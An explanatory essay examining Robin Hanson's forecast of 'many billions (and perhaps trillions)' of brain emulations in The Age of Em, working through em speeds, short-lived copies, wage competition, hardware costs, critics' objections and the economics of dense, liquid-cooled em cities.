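# The Projected Population of Brain Emulations in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

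## What the book predicts and what counts as one em

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a future economy in which nearly all workers are computer models of human brains, which he calls brain emulations, or ems. Hanson teaches at George Mason University, has a master's degree in physics and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. The book's range reflects that background, from the cooling pipes of em cities to em wages, law, marriage and swearing. Oxford University Press published the book in 2016 and a revised paperback in 2018.

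Hanson expects ems to arrive within roughly a century and to number at least in the billions during an era that lasts a year or two of calendar time. This figure needs much more explanation than a count of people would, because an em can run at almost any speed, exist for a single afternoon, or sit in storage without running at all.

### How to make an em

To make an em, researchers scan a particular person's brain in enough spatial and chemical detail to record where each cell is, what type it is and what it connects to. They also need a model of how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals on. A fast parallel computer then runs the scan and the cell models together as a model of the whole brain. Shortly after the book's *Introduction*, Hanson defines an em as good enough when its overall input-output behaviour is close to that of the original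 human. People could talk to such an em and persuade it to do useful work. When Hanson presented the idea in his 2017 TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, none of the necessary technologies was ready.

When the science writer Horgan asked in *When Simulations Replace Reality* how engineers could emulate the brain when scientists cannot explain it, Hanson answered that the engineers need to know only how each cell type processes signals, not why those signals add up to a mind. He compared this to moving an old program to a new machine. A programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new machine look like the old one, and move the program across without reading it.

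Because of this shortcut, an em's inner workings remain largely unexplained. Its owner can switch it on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it faster or slower, but can make only a limited set of changes to its design. Copying matters most for population. A new copy has the same memories, skills and personality as the em it came from, but the two have different experiences from then on, and Hanson treats them as two ems. He calls all the copies descended from one original human a clan, and he expects about a thousand clans to supply most of the workforce.

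### The wording of the claim

Hanson predicts "many billions (and perhaps trillions)" of ems, most of them in a few dense cities.

Readers often remember the book's "perhaps" trillions of ems as a prediction. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote of "the literally trillions of ems likely to make up the world", and had the population reach the trillions only a few years after the first em. The mistake is easy to make because Hanson also extrapolates from the sizes of past human communities to communities of about a trillion in the next era. That is a separate argument, based on historical trends, and it does not make a population of trillions a prediction.

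Hanson's later statements do not raise the figure. His TED talk gives no head count. In a longer talk on *The Age of Em* from the same year, he said that most ems would be copies of a few hundred people and would each have "millions or billions" of fellow copies. As an illustration (the arithmetic is not Hanson's), 300 clans with a million to a billion members each would total 300 million to 300 billion ems. The book's thousand clans would total one billion to one trillion, which fits the published phrase well but also shows how loose it is. In a new preface for the 2018 edition, posted on his blog Overcoming Bias as *Age of Em Paperback*, he revisits the odds that his analysis will prove useful but gives no new population figure.

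### Speed

Human brains all run at about the same speed, but an em's speed depends on how much hardware someone pays for. Hanson thinks ems could plausibly run anywhere from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. He estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over this range, so the fastest would cost about a trillion times as much to run as the slowest.

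The upper end comes from comparing signal speeds. Nerve fibres in the brain carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. Up to about that ratio, signal delays inside the em's brain should not stop it from speeding up. The lower end depends on memory. Katja Grace, who gathered numbers for the book, explained in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015) that an em running at half speed needs half the computing power but just as much memory to hold the contents of its brain. Slowing down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main expense. From her figures, Hanson estimated that the slowest ems would run at between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle guess of one ten-billionth, which makes the book's limit of a million-fold slowdown cautious.

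Most working ems are far from either extreme. Hanson's best guess for the typical speed is about 1,000 times human, and he calls an em at that speed a kilo-em. The faster ems run, the closer together they must be to talk without noticeable delay, and for kilo-ems the limit is about 15 kilometres. If ems run much slower, the economy changes enough during their careers to make their training out of date. Neither constraint determines the speed precisely, and in the chapter *Variations* Hanson claims only that his estimate is within a factor of four.

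Because the hardware an em needs is proportional to its speed, the number of ems is a poor measure of how much hardware a population uses or how much thinking it does. For example (this illustration is not from the book), hardware that runs one billion kilo-ems, each at a thousand times human speed, could instead run one trillion ems at human speed. The total amount of subjective experience per day would be the same.

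The speed-weighted population counts each em in proportion to its speed, so one kilo-em counts as 1,000. By this measure, both versions of the city have a population of one trillion. Hanson thinks "one em, one vote" would work badly and that votes weighted by speed might do better. In *Variations*, he expects the speed-weighted population to outgrow the em economy as computing gets cheaper.

Hanson does not say which measure he uses for "many billions (and perhaps trillions)". The plain reading is a head count, since the phrase is about ems and doesn't mention weighting. If so, and if the typical em is a kilo-em, which runs about a thousand times as fast as a human, then many billions of ems would amount to many trillions in human-speed terms, and a trillion ems would amount to a quadrillion. An em population the size of today's humanity would be about a thousand times larger in human-speed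 terms.

### Spurs, retirees and stored copies

An em can split off a copy, called a spur, to do a task and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson states that most ems at any one time are spurs, so most of the ems in the head count would be short-lived. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* he put their working life at a few hours, and in the book many spur tasks take about one subjective hour. His favourite example is a plumber who remembers twenty years of two-hour working days. Each day a thousand copies of the plumber each did a two-hour job, and one of them carried on to the next morning.

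The size of the em population depends heavily on whether one counts the ems running at a given moment or all the ems that run over some period. A kilo-em experiences a subjective hour in 3.6 seconds. Suppose a city has room for one billion kilo-ems and fills every place with one-hour spurs. It never holds more than a billion ems at once, but it runs a trillion of them in an hour of calendar time. Hanson's sentence describes the ems to be found in cities "during the em era", which most naturally means the number present at once. On a cumulative count, "perhaps trillions" would be far too low.

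Retirees also complicate the count, because very slow ones take up almost no hardware but still count as heads. Hanson expects an em's mind to grow inflexible after one or a few subjective centuries and lose out to younger copies. The em can then retire cheaply by slowing down, since running at 1% of its working speed costs 1% as much. In the city with room for a billion kilo-ems, 0.1% of the hardware would support a trillion retirees at a thousandth of human speed.

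The table sets these cases side by side. All the figures are illustrations, and every row uses the same hardware.

| Use of the hardware | Ems running | Speed-weighted population |
|---|---|---|
| All at 4,000 times human speed | 250 million | 1 trillion |
| All at 1,000 times human speed | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| All at 250 times human speed | 4 billion | 1 trillion |
| All at human speed | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
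| 99.9% for kilo-ems, 0.1% for retirees at a thousandth of human speed | about 1 trillion | 1 trillion |

Hanson's estimate of typical speed is uncertain by a factor of four, which changes the head count sixteenfold. The last row is hard to reconcile with his claim that most ems are spurs, because retirees in that city outnumber all the workers by a thousand to one. It is unclear from his wording whether he expects most spurs to end and comparatively few ems to retire, or excludes the slowest retirees when he speaks of "most ems".

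Stored copies are easier to classify. Hanson calculates that ems could afford to save an archive copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, which is every 0.3 seconds for a kilo-em. At that rate, one kilo-em could produce 288,000 copies in a calendar day. These copies do no work and experience nothing until someone runs them, so they should not be counted as part of the population.

### What kind of forecast this is

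The book's predictions depend on an assumption from an earlier paper. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would follow if people learned to copy minds into computers before they learned to build human-level artificial intelligence in some other way. In the book, he assumes that other AI is still less than halfway to human ability when cheap ems arrive, so employers want em labour in huge quantities. His evidence was informal conversations with experienced AI researchers, who told him their fields had covered 5 to 10% of the distance in twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries. This estimate predates large language models and has held up worse than any other part of the argument.

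Critics at the time disputed Hanson's prediction that ems would arrive before other human-level AI. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI in under fifty years, yet accepted a date for brain emulation from a few enthusiastic futurists and consulted no neuroscientists. He also argued that engineers usually build a technology from scratch long before they can copy the biological version, and that emulation projects were still struggling with a nematode worm. The writer Calum Chace called Hanson's ordering dogmatic. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Chace on Age of Em* that thinking one event likelier to come first is no more dogmatic than thinking the opposite. That is a fair answer to the charge of dogmatism, but it adds no evidence that ems will come first, and the population figure doesn't apply if they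 don't.

Given the condition, Hanson works out a single future in detail, his baseline scenario, to give other analysts something definite to vary. Where he must choose a value or an assumption, he takes either the most likely one or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. For example, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and he describes his subject as what would happen if people "did the least to avoid it". He calls the results "educated and often weak guesses". Alexander quotes the odds from the first edition: at least a 30% chance that the analysis usefully informs the future if the key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. In the paperback preface, the overall figure is at least 5%. Hanson gives these odds for the analysis as a whole and gives none for the population estimate.

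Alexander doubted that anyone can forecast in such detail. Hanson had defended such forecasting with examples of successful predictions, but Alexander pointed out that nearly all of them were about simple quantities only ten to thirty years ahead. The exception was an article from 1900 in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Alexander went through its 28 predictions, which included strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X and Q, and judged only eight to be even somewhat correct.

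The em population falls between these two kinds of forecast. Population is a simple quantity, and one of Hanson's better examples, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener about the year 2000, got it right. But Kahn and Wiener were projecting an existing population over 33 years. Hanson has no ems to count and no em birth rate to project, so his number has to come from theory. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, he replied that he claims expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change, and much less on whether they will be. He also noted that Alexander had accepted nearly everything the book says about those consequences, its main subject. He did not address Watkins.

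Seth Baum (2017) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*. He praised it as by far the most detailed account of an em world, but found some of the extrapolations strained and thought others, such as the pages on prediction markets, reflected Hanson's personal tastes. "Different authors would often reach different conclusions about the same topic", he wrote. Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that futurists habitually imagine better machines but forget to imagine better institutions, and that a very competitive world should adopt both. This answers the complaint about taste but not the broader remark, which matters for the population figure because Hanson gets to his billions by assuming that nobody effectively limits copying. He lists laws against copying as a variation on his baseline, and an author who started from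 such laws would predict far fewer ems.

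## How hardware costs and wage competition set the number

If nobody limits copying, Hanson expects people to keep copying ems as long as one more copy would earn more than it costs. Each em needs hardware to run on, and in his baseline scenario ems pay for most of that hardware through their own work.

Economists call this kind of argument Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than total output. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's and one of the book's harshest critics, praised this part of it. He wrote on the economics website Econlib that the model has failed for biological humans for centuries but "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

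### Why wages fall

Copying an em costs almost nothing. A human worker takes decades to raise and train, while a copied em can start work as soon as someone loads it onto available hardware. The supply of workers can therefore grow as fast as factories can make computers.

Enough ems also have to agree to be copied. In his 1994 paper, Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who has become an em and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy would start without her possessions, spouse or job, but it could earn a lawyer's wage, and she agrees if that wage would give it a life worth living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its own hardware. Each new copy pushes lawyers' wages down, and she keeps agreeing to more until the wage reaches the least she would accept.

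The result would be much the same even if most ems refused to be copied. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing ems in each trade, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Those few can supply all the copies that employers want. Many of the original lawyers, for example, would then lose their jobs, even though the total number of lawyers had risen.

Hanson concedes that few people today who would make productive ems would work for subsistence pay. Even the least demanding lawyer might insist on a comfortable life. Hanson expects selection to change this, because ems who accept low pay leave more copies, the copies share their values, and lenders look for capable people who will work for little. Wages stop falling when an em living on less would work too badly to earn even that smaller amount. Ems who copy themselves just because they like having copies would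 be numerous for a while, but he expects them to be outcompeted in the long run, so paid work limits the population even if some ems want more copies.

### The wage rule

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a rule for the wage in each type of job. As a formula, it is:

wage = hardware and running cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete

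The last term refers to two ems because a single suitable em could demand much higher pay. The middle term shrinks as the trade grows, since one em can train and then be copied as many times as employers want. As an invented example, suppose hardware for a career in some trade costs $10,000, training costs $1 million, and attracting a second competitor takes $2,000 of extra pay.

| Trained copies | Hardware | Training per copy | Extra pay | Wage over the career |
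|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 | $112,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $13,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1 | $2,000 | $12,001 |

Rare specialists stay expensive, but in a trade with a million copies the wage is only about 20% above the hardware cost, even though the training cost a hundred times as much as the hardware. Talented workers also stop earning more than others, because employers can have as many copies of the best worker as they like. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson infers that the em economy would employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than a similar economy today, since lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors.

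How much extra pay a job needs depends on how many good candidates there are. Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for em jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks (small changes to an em's mind). Pairing each human with each tweak, for example, gives a million different candidates, so few jobs would have only one em who could do them well.

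In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a similar result for artificial general intelligence. In his model, computers can do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, and human wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. He finds that labour's share of income falls to zero, whereas Hanson expects it to rise. This is mostly a difference in accounting, because Hanson's ems receive wages and spend most of them on hardware, while Restrepo counts the equivalent money as income from computing.

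### From the wage to the population

The number of em workers also depends on how much em labour employers would buy at a given wage. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly employment responds to wages. At an elasticity of 2, for example, a 1% wage cut raises employment by about 2%. If the elasticity is constant, employment is proportional to 1 ÷ wage^elasticity.

Suppose employers hire a billion ems at $12,000 a year each. The cost of hardware then falls tenfold, and later tenfold again, and wages fall with it. The figures are illustrative, and all the ems run at the same speed.

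| Yearly wage | Ems employed at elasticity 1 | Ems employed at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| $1,200 | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| $120 | 100 billion | 10 trillion |

Total pay stays at $12 trillion a year if the elasticity is 1, but rises tenfold with each fall in cost if the elasticity is 2. The two figures in the final row differ only in the elasticity assumed, and they span most of the range from Hanson's "many billions" to his "perhaps trillions".

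An elasticity of 2 is not especially high. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a standard model in which output depends on labour raised to the power 0.7 and capital raised to the power 0.3. If capital stays fixed, that model implies an elasticity of about 3.3, and a tenfold fall in wages would multiply employment by more than 2,000. But the elasticity could be below 1 if ems needed some other input that was hard to expand.

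Demand would also change as the economy grew. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AI workers can multiply as fast as factories make hardware, which lowers wages unless capital or technology keeps up. In *Variations*, Hanson expects em wages to fall along with computing costs. If the economy doubled while the wage per em halved, and total wages stayed the same share of income, the em workforce would quadruple.

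In Restrepo's model, once computers do all the work that is essential for growth, output rises in proportion to computing power, so an extra unit of computing is always worth the same amount. If ems did this work, employers would never run out of uses for them. The population would then depend on how much hardware the economy could build and how much each em needed.

Hanson does not appear to have published a derivation of his total. The book's "Many Ems" section would be the natural place for one. In his summary of the chapter, Hanson's main point is that people usually create ems for jobs worth a few times the cost of the hardware. This explains why someone would make another em, but without a demand curve it does not determine how many would be made. The 1994 paper's section on the population explosion describes the limits in words. Hanson suggests there that billions of tiny robot-bodied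 uploads could live in one high-rise building, and that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, but he calculates neither figure from demand. His "many billions (and perhaps trillions)" is best read as a judgement that fits the wage argument, as many other numbers would.

### What one em would cost

The hardware cost is very uncertain because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call this a central unresolved question in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and repeat a 2008 range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for a human brain. The requirement is near the bottom of that range if simple models of brain cells are enough, and much higher if the emulation must track molecules inside the cells.

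Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a dollar's worth of machine-learning hardware in 2023 performed about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year. At that rate, a brain that needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²² a year, would require $15,000 of hardware. The table extends this calculation to other estimates, and its last column uses Restrepo's figure of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers.

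| Operations per second | Hardware for one human-speed em | Hardware for one kilo-em | Human-speed ems the world's computers could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | $15,000 | $15 million | 1 million |
| 10¹⁶ | $150,000 | $150 million | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | $15 million | $15 billion | 1,000 |
| 10²² | $150 billion | $150 trillion | none |
| 10²⁵ | $150 trillion | $150 quadrillion | none |
| 10³⁰ | $15 quintillion | $15 sextillion | none |

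Hanson used the lowest figure in 1994. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶ as a convenient unit for measuring a civilisation's computing power, but warns that this much computing would not necessarily reproduce a mind. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) reports a median of 10¹⁸ from a collection of estimates, and had himself used 10²² to 10²⁵ to be safe. He notes that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy required "will give you any answer you want". Calculating the cost in dollars this way has the same problem.

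At the upper end of the cost estimates, there would be no em population, because a single em at human speed would cost well over 100,000 years of the world's present economic output. The price of computing would have to halve fifty times before that em cost $15,000. If the price kept halving every two years, this would take a century.

Even the lower end does not give billions of ems at these prices. A billion kilo-ems would need a million times the world's present computing capacity, and the hardware would cost more than a century of world output. The real costs may be higher still. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains are memory and the connections between chips, and the price per operation does not capture these well.

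Hanson's forecast is conditional on cheap ems, so if emulating a brain required 10²⁵ operations per second, that would delay or prevent his era without refuting his account of it. But "cheap" only has to mean cheaper than a human worker. The em population depends enormously on how much further the cost falls after that, as the demand table showed, and current estimates of the brain's computing needs vary far too widely to predict it.

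### Limits on copying and pay

Governments could ban, restrict or tax copying. In 1994, Hanson argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop uploads anyway, and that people might make copies in secret even under a world government. He preferred to tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. In *The Age of Em*, he accepts that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying but says it would need a level of surveillance that is hard to manage. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise think that regulation could hold back growth from AI, but generally only with lasting global coordination.

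Minimum wages would work in a similar way. Hanson told io9 that a place with a high minimum wage would be at a disadvantage against its competitors. The further the legal wage rose above the natural one, he said, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade it by using hidden copies of themselves. Stopping them might take draconian enforcement.

Any of these policies would directly change the number of ems if governments could enforce it. A minimum wage at four times the competitive level would cut employment to a quarter if the elasticity of labor demand were 1, and to a sixteenth if it were 2. Hanson's point about evasion is convincing for small numbers of copies but weaker for billions, which would need amounts of hardware and electricity that are difficult to hide. With most ems in a few cities, only a few governments would have to agree, but they would still be competing with one another,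 and Hanson's case depends mainly on that competition.

Even without a legal minimum, ems might keep wages somewhat above subsistence. In a 2016 blog review of the book, Peter McCluskey asked whether Hanson meant 50% above subsistence or 1%, and thought he was hinting at 50%. Hanson has since argued that clans would pay for their members' training and marketing and take a share of their wages, so a copy could not agree to work for exactly its hardware cost.

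Whether wages are 1% or 50% above subsistence could determine whether an em works constantly or has some regular leisure, but it matters much less for the size of the population. Wages 1% above subsistence would support about 1.5 times as many ems as wages 50% above it if the elasticity is 1, and about 2.2 times as many if it is 2. Both differences are well within Hanson's own margin of a factor of four.

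### Who buys the work

In the comments on Caplan's critique at Econlib (2016), a reader, Bill Woolsey, asked what the ems would produce and why. They might make goods for retired humans, entertainment for other ems, or computers and power plants to house more ems, and he found something "very uneconomic" about the picture. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

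Ems working mostly for other ems would have a precedent, since most farmers in history grew food mainly to feed other farmers. If ems worked only for humans, demand for them would level off once humans had all the services they wanted. If ems mostly build and run the hardware for other ems, each new em adds to demand as well as supply. The population can then keep growing as long as an em produces more than it uses up and the owners of the hardware, including many retired humans, reinvest their profits instead of spending them.

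Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, starts from what people want and reaches a different forecast from Hanson's. He counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence, a much broader category than ems. He estimates there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. In his median case most are virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters, and he expects demand to limit their number more than computing power does. He notes that the number of systems in social roles like these is more likely to depend on the number of humans, while the number in other uses may not. For Hanson's forecast of trillions to hold, most ems would have to be in those other uses.

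### Would ems be slaves?

Caplan's main objection on Econlib concerns how ems would live. He asks why employers who can pick the few people they copy would not choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and why owners would not threaten ems with pain. He argues that employers today avoid such threats because free workers would quit, which slaves cannot do, and that fear of execution strongly motivated even Stalin's nuclear scientists.

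Hanson summarised the dispute in *Caplan Debate Status*. He had replied that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers are not especially productive today, and he noted that Caplan had conceded that Soviet and Nazi slaves normally had low productivity. At Hanson's invitation, Caplan checked five random pages of the book and judged them 80% wrong. Using the same list, Hanson put the figure at 63% and attributed half of those errors to Caplan's assumption that ems would be literally like robots.

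Caplan added that most humans, and so their legal systems, would not see ems as human, which would leave the first owners free to enslave them. Hanson answered that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment as ems or die against their will. That is a reasonable point about volunteers, but it doesn't apply to people whose minds are stolen later, which Hanson treats as a serious danger.

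Whether ems are enslaved or free would matter enormously to them but would hardly change how many there are. An owner deciding whether to run another slave makes nearly the same calculation as an employer deciding whether to hire another free em, because both must pay for the hardware. Hanson told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. In the earlier example with a million trained copies, an owner would save at most the $2,000 of extra pay. If that saving lowered the price of em labour, there would be about 20% more ems at an elasticity of 1 and 44% more at an elasticity of 2, before counting the cost of guarding them. In another post on Econlib, Caplan had already agreed with Hanson that intelligent machines will vastly outnumber humans and earn only subsistence wages.

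## Why most ems would live in a few hot, dense cities

Hanson expects nearly all the hardware that runs ems to be in a handful of enormous cities, or possibly just one. His reasons, which come mostly from urban economics, support his predictions about where ems would live better than his predictions about how many there would be.

### Cities without traffic

Agglomeration economies are the gains from being near other people and firms. In *Agglomeration economies*, Mulley (2025) describes the growth of big cities as a trade-off between these gains and the drawbacks of urban life.

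Hanson reports that when a city's population doubles today, productivity per person tends to rise by about 10%. The larger city also has about 21% more patents and 11% less road per person, but it has 12% more crime and 34% higher traffic congestion costs. These percentages compound with each doubling. If the same rates held while a city of a million doubled twenty times to reach a trillion, each resident would be 6.7 times as productive but would bear almost 350 times the congestion cost.

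Most ems would avoid traffic congestion because they could meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware. Hanson thinks this could shift the population towards much larger cities, and he sees an earlier shift in the same direction. In the farming era, towns of any given size together held about a third more people than towns twice as large, so most people lived in the smallest ones. In rich countries today, these totals are about equal across sizes, from towns of a few thousand people to the largest city a nation can support. If the shift went further, most of the population would live in the largest cities. Hanson expects these to be city-states, since a city that held most of a nation's population would in effect be the nation.

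### How far apart kilo-ems can live

Ems who met virtually would still need to live near each other, because signals take time to travel. For a good meeting, Hanson requires the signal delay to be shorter than the participants' reaction time. Light takes 50 microseconds to travel 15 kilometres, so a remark and its reply take at least 100 microseconds. A kilo-em would experience this as a tenth of a second, about human reaction time, which would explain the 15-kilometre limit. The other distances in the table follow from this limit, in inverse proportion to em speed.

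| Em speed relative to a human | Greatest distance for a natural meeting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km |
| 250 | 60 km |
| 1,000 | 15 km |
| 4,000 | 3.75 km |
| 1 million | 15 m |

An em at human speed could chat comfortably with colleagues on another continent and would have little reason to pay city rents. A kilo-em calling someone 6,000 kilometres away would wait at least 40 subjective seconds for each reply. Moving objects is even slower, since a truck that crosses a city in 15 minutes takes more than ten subjective days for a kilo-em. Hanson expects ems to make most goods very close to where they use them.

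The 15-kilometre limit applies to meetings, so a city could be wider if ems on opposite edges seldom met. Hanson thinks that em speeds would cluster into classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, and that cities might have separate districts for each class. In *Variations* he says typical speeds may slowly decline during the era, because a growing economy makes cities wider and signals take longer to cross them.

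### Would ems need cities at all?

Baum found some of Hanson's extrapolations strained, including the one about em cities. Hanson claims that ems would still benefit from clustering in cities, and supports this by citing a popular article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum accepted that the data centres are large and that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but pointed out that large data centres don't necessarily imply large em cities.

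Hanson, who has taught urban economics, was surprised by the doubt. He replied on Overcoming Bias that travel congestion, one of the main forces against concentration, would be much weaker for ems, while most of the forces favouring it would remain strong. He called em cities "a quite safe prediction".

This is a better argument than the Amazon article, but virtual meetings might weaken the forces that favour cities as well as those against them. The economist Edward Glaeser, in his *Introduction* to a collection on the subject, writes that the benefits of agglomeration "all ultimately come from transport costs savings". If ems can meet cheaply without living near each other, they avoid traffic but also have less reason to live in cities. But history supports Hanson here: Glaeser (2010), in *Agglomeration Economics*, notes the paradox that cities have become more important even as transport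 and communication have become cheaper. Distance also matters again at high speeds, as the 40-second wait shows. Concentration therefore looks like one of the book's safer predictions if most ems are fast, whether cities hold a billion ems or a trillion.

### From bands to a trillion

Hanson noted in his blog post *A City Is A Village Of Villages* that a typical community's population in each era was roughly the square of that in the era before. He extended the pattern back to the extended family and forward one step, to communities of a trillion.

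| Community | Usual range | Middle size | Middle size squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended family | 4 to 8 | 6 | 36 |
| Forager band | 20 to 50 | 30 | 900 |
| Farming village | 300 to 3,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Industrial city | 100,000 to 10 million | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Next era's community | 10 billion to 100 trillion | 1 trillion | |

The ends of the range in the last row match the squares of 100,000 and 10 million, the low and high figures for cities today. The range therefore reflects the spread in city sizes but not any doubt about whether squaring is the right rule.

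That doubt is considerable. The three human eras supply only two steps from one size to the next, and the middle sizes are round numbers. In the book, for instance, Hanson gives farming communities a range of 500 to 2,000. If the typical village had 500 people instead of 1,000, the exponent would be about 1.8 for the first step and 2.2 for the second, where squaring requires 2 for both. Applied to a city of a million, those two exponents give communities of about 90 billion and 20 trillion. Someone who noticed instead that cities are a thousand times larger than villages, and multiplied by a thousand again, would predict a billion. (These alternatives are illustrations, not Hanson's.)

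Shortly after the book's *Introduction*, Hanson calls such predictions "fantastic" and says they rest on poorly understood regularities and "only a few data points". He uses them to give some idea of how large the next change might be. In the blog post, he shows that the pattern must end, because one more squaring would give a community of a trillion trillion, which would take far more economic growth than any past era has produced.

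Hanson offers some independent support in the post, writing that he had already estimated em communities of about a trillion from "other considerations". The two he names are that ems could take up much less space than humans and that virtual visits would relieve congestion. Both remove obstacles to a very large city, but neither gives an estimate of its population.

A trillion ems would fit easily in one city at human speed, but at kilo-em speed they would fit only with much more compact hardware. If each ran at human speed on hardware the size of a brain, about 1.5 litres, and cooling pipes took up as much room again, they would form a layer 17 metres deep across a round city 15 kilometres wide, with a ground area of 177 square kilometres. According to a post on Econlib (2008), all the land on Earth would hold almost exactly a trillion people at Singapore's population density, so the em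 city would be nearly 900,000 times as dense as Singapore. If all trillion were kilo-ems and each needed a thousand times as much of the same hardware, the layer would be 17 kilometres deep, almost twice the height of Everest.

### A trillion per city and "many billions" in all

A few cities of a trillion ems each would hold several trillion, which fits Hanson's "perhaps trillions" but is well above his main figure of "many billions". With five cities, the two figures could fit together in several ways:

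| What each city holds | Total ems in five cities |
|---|---|
| A trillion ems | 5 trillion |
| A speed-weighted trillion, all kilo-ems | 5 billion |
| Ten billion ems, the bottom of the historical range | 50 billion |

Counting by speed brings the total down to billions, though five billion is rather few for "many billions". Past communities don't show which count to use, because all their members ran at human speed and both counts give the same answer. Hanson's wording favours a head count, since he ends the post by asking what to call a city of "a trillion souls". On the simplest reading, he treats the trillion as a rough indication of scale and expects the actual total to be lower, without ruling out a trillion. Even the bottom of his range gives many billions.

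### Getting the heat out

Computers turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, so a city packed with them needs a huge amount of cooling. In Hanson's design, pipes bring in a slurry of ice and water and carry out water near boiling point. The large temperature difference reduces the amount of water needed, because a litre warmed from freezing to near boiling carries away about ten times as much heat as a litre warmed by ten degrees. The ice also absorbs heat as it melts.

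The hardware then has to run nearly as hot as the water leaving it. Chamayou (2026) writes that today's processors slow down and fail more often above certain temperatures, and that new AI chips give off more heat than conventional air cooling can remove. The trend in AI chips supports Hanson's choice of liquid cooling, but his near-boiling temperatures would require heat-tolerant hardware. Otherwise the water would have to leave cooler, and the city would need more of it.

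Humans would mostly stay out of these cities, which the chapter *Infrastructure* describes as perhaps domed, with temperatures, pressures and chemicals that could be toxic to people. High rents near the centre would make buildings taller and deeper, and would justify paying more for computers that do more in less space. Hanson expects such cities to be on coasts and nearer the poles, where cold water is plentiful. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he speculates that the first might appear in Norway.

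Hanson (2013) argues in *A Future Of Pipes* that heat need not limit a city's size, even though a city's volume grows faster than the surface through which coolant can enter. Branching pipes, arranged rather like blood vessels, can reach every part of a city at a cost that rises only with the logarithm of its size. Each time the city's volume doubles, the share taken up by pipes rises by the same amount. The economic gains from size grow faster than a logarithm, so in a large enough city they outweigh the cost of cooling.

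If the share of space taken up by pipes really rose by a fixed amount with every doubling, it would eventually reach 100%, leaving no room for computers. Engineers could put this off by pumping at higher pressure instead of adding pipes, which uses more energy but saves space. Hanson's argument also requires a large supply of cold water or air outside the city, and the amount needed depends on the total heat, however good the pipes are.

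### Reversible computing

Hanson expects ems to produce much less heat than today's computers would for the same work. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computer gates in effect erase many bits per operation. Hanson estimated that by about 2035 engineers would cut the energy per operation to the minimum for erasing a bit. After that, further savings would require reversible computing, in which the hardware rarely erases anything.

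Gates have to switch slowly and smoothly to avoid erasing bits. A gate running at half the speed erases half as many bits per operation and performs half as many operations per second, so it uses a quarter of the power. Slow gates are therefore more efficient, but the owner needs more of them to do the same computation.

Hanson works out the best compromise with a short calculation. Let N be the number of processors, s their speed, p the price of a processor and q the price of energy and cooling. Then:

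- output = N × s
- cost = p × N + q × N × s²
- cost per unit of output = p/s + q × s

The last expression is lowest when its two terms are equal, so the owner spends as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. Hanson infers from this that pipes would fill about half the city's volume. This inference is less rigorous, because the energy and cooling half of the budget also pays for power plants and cables, and a dollar's worth of pipe may not take up the same space as a dollar's worth of computer.

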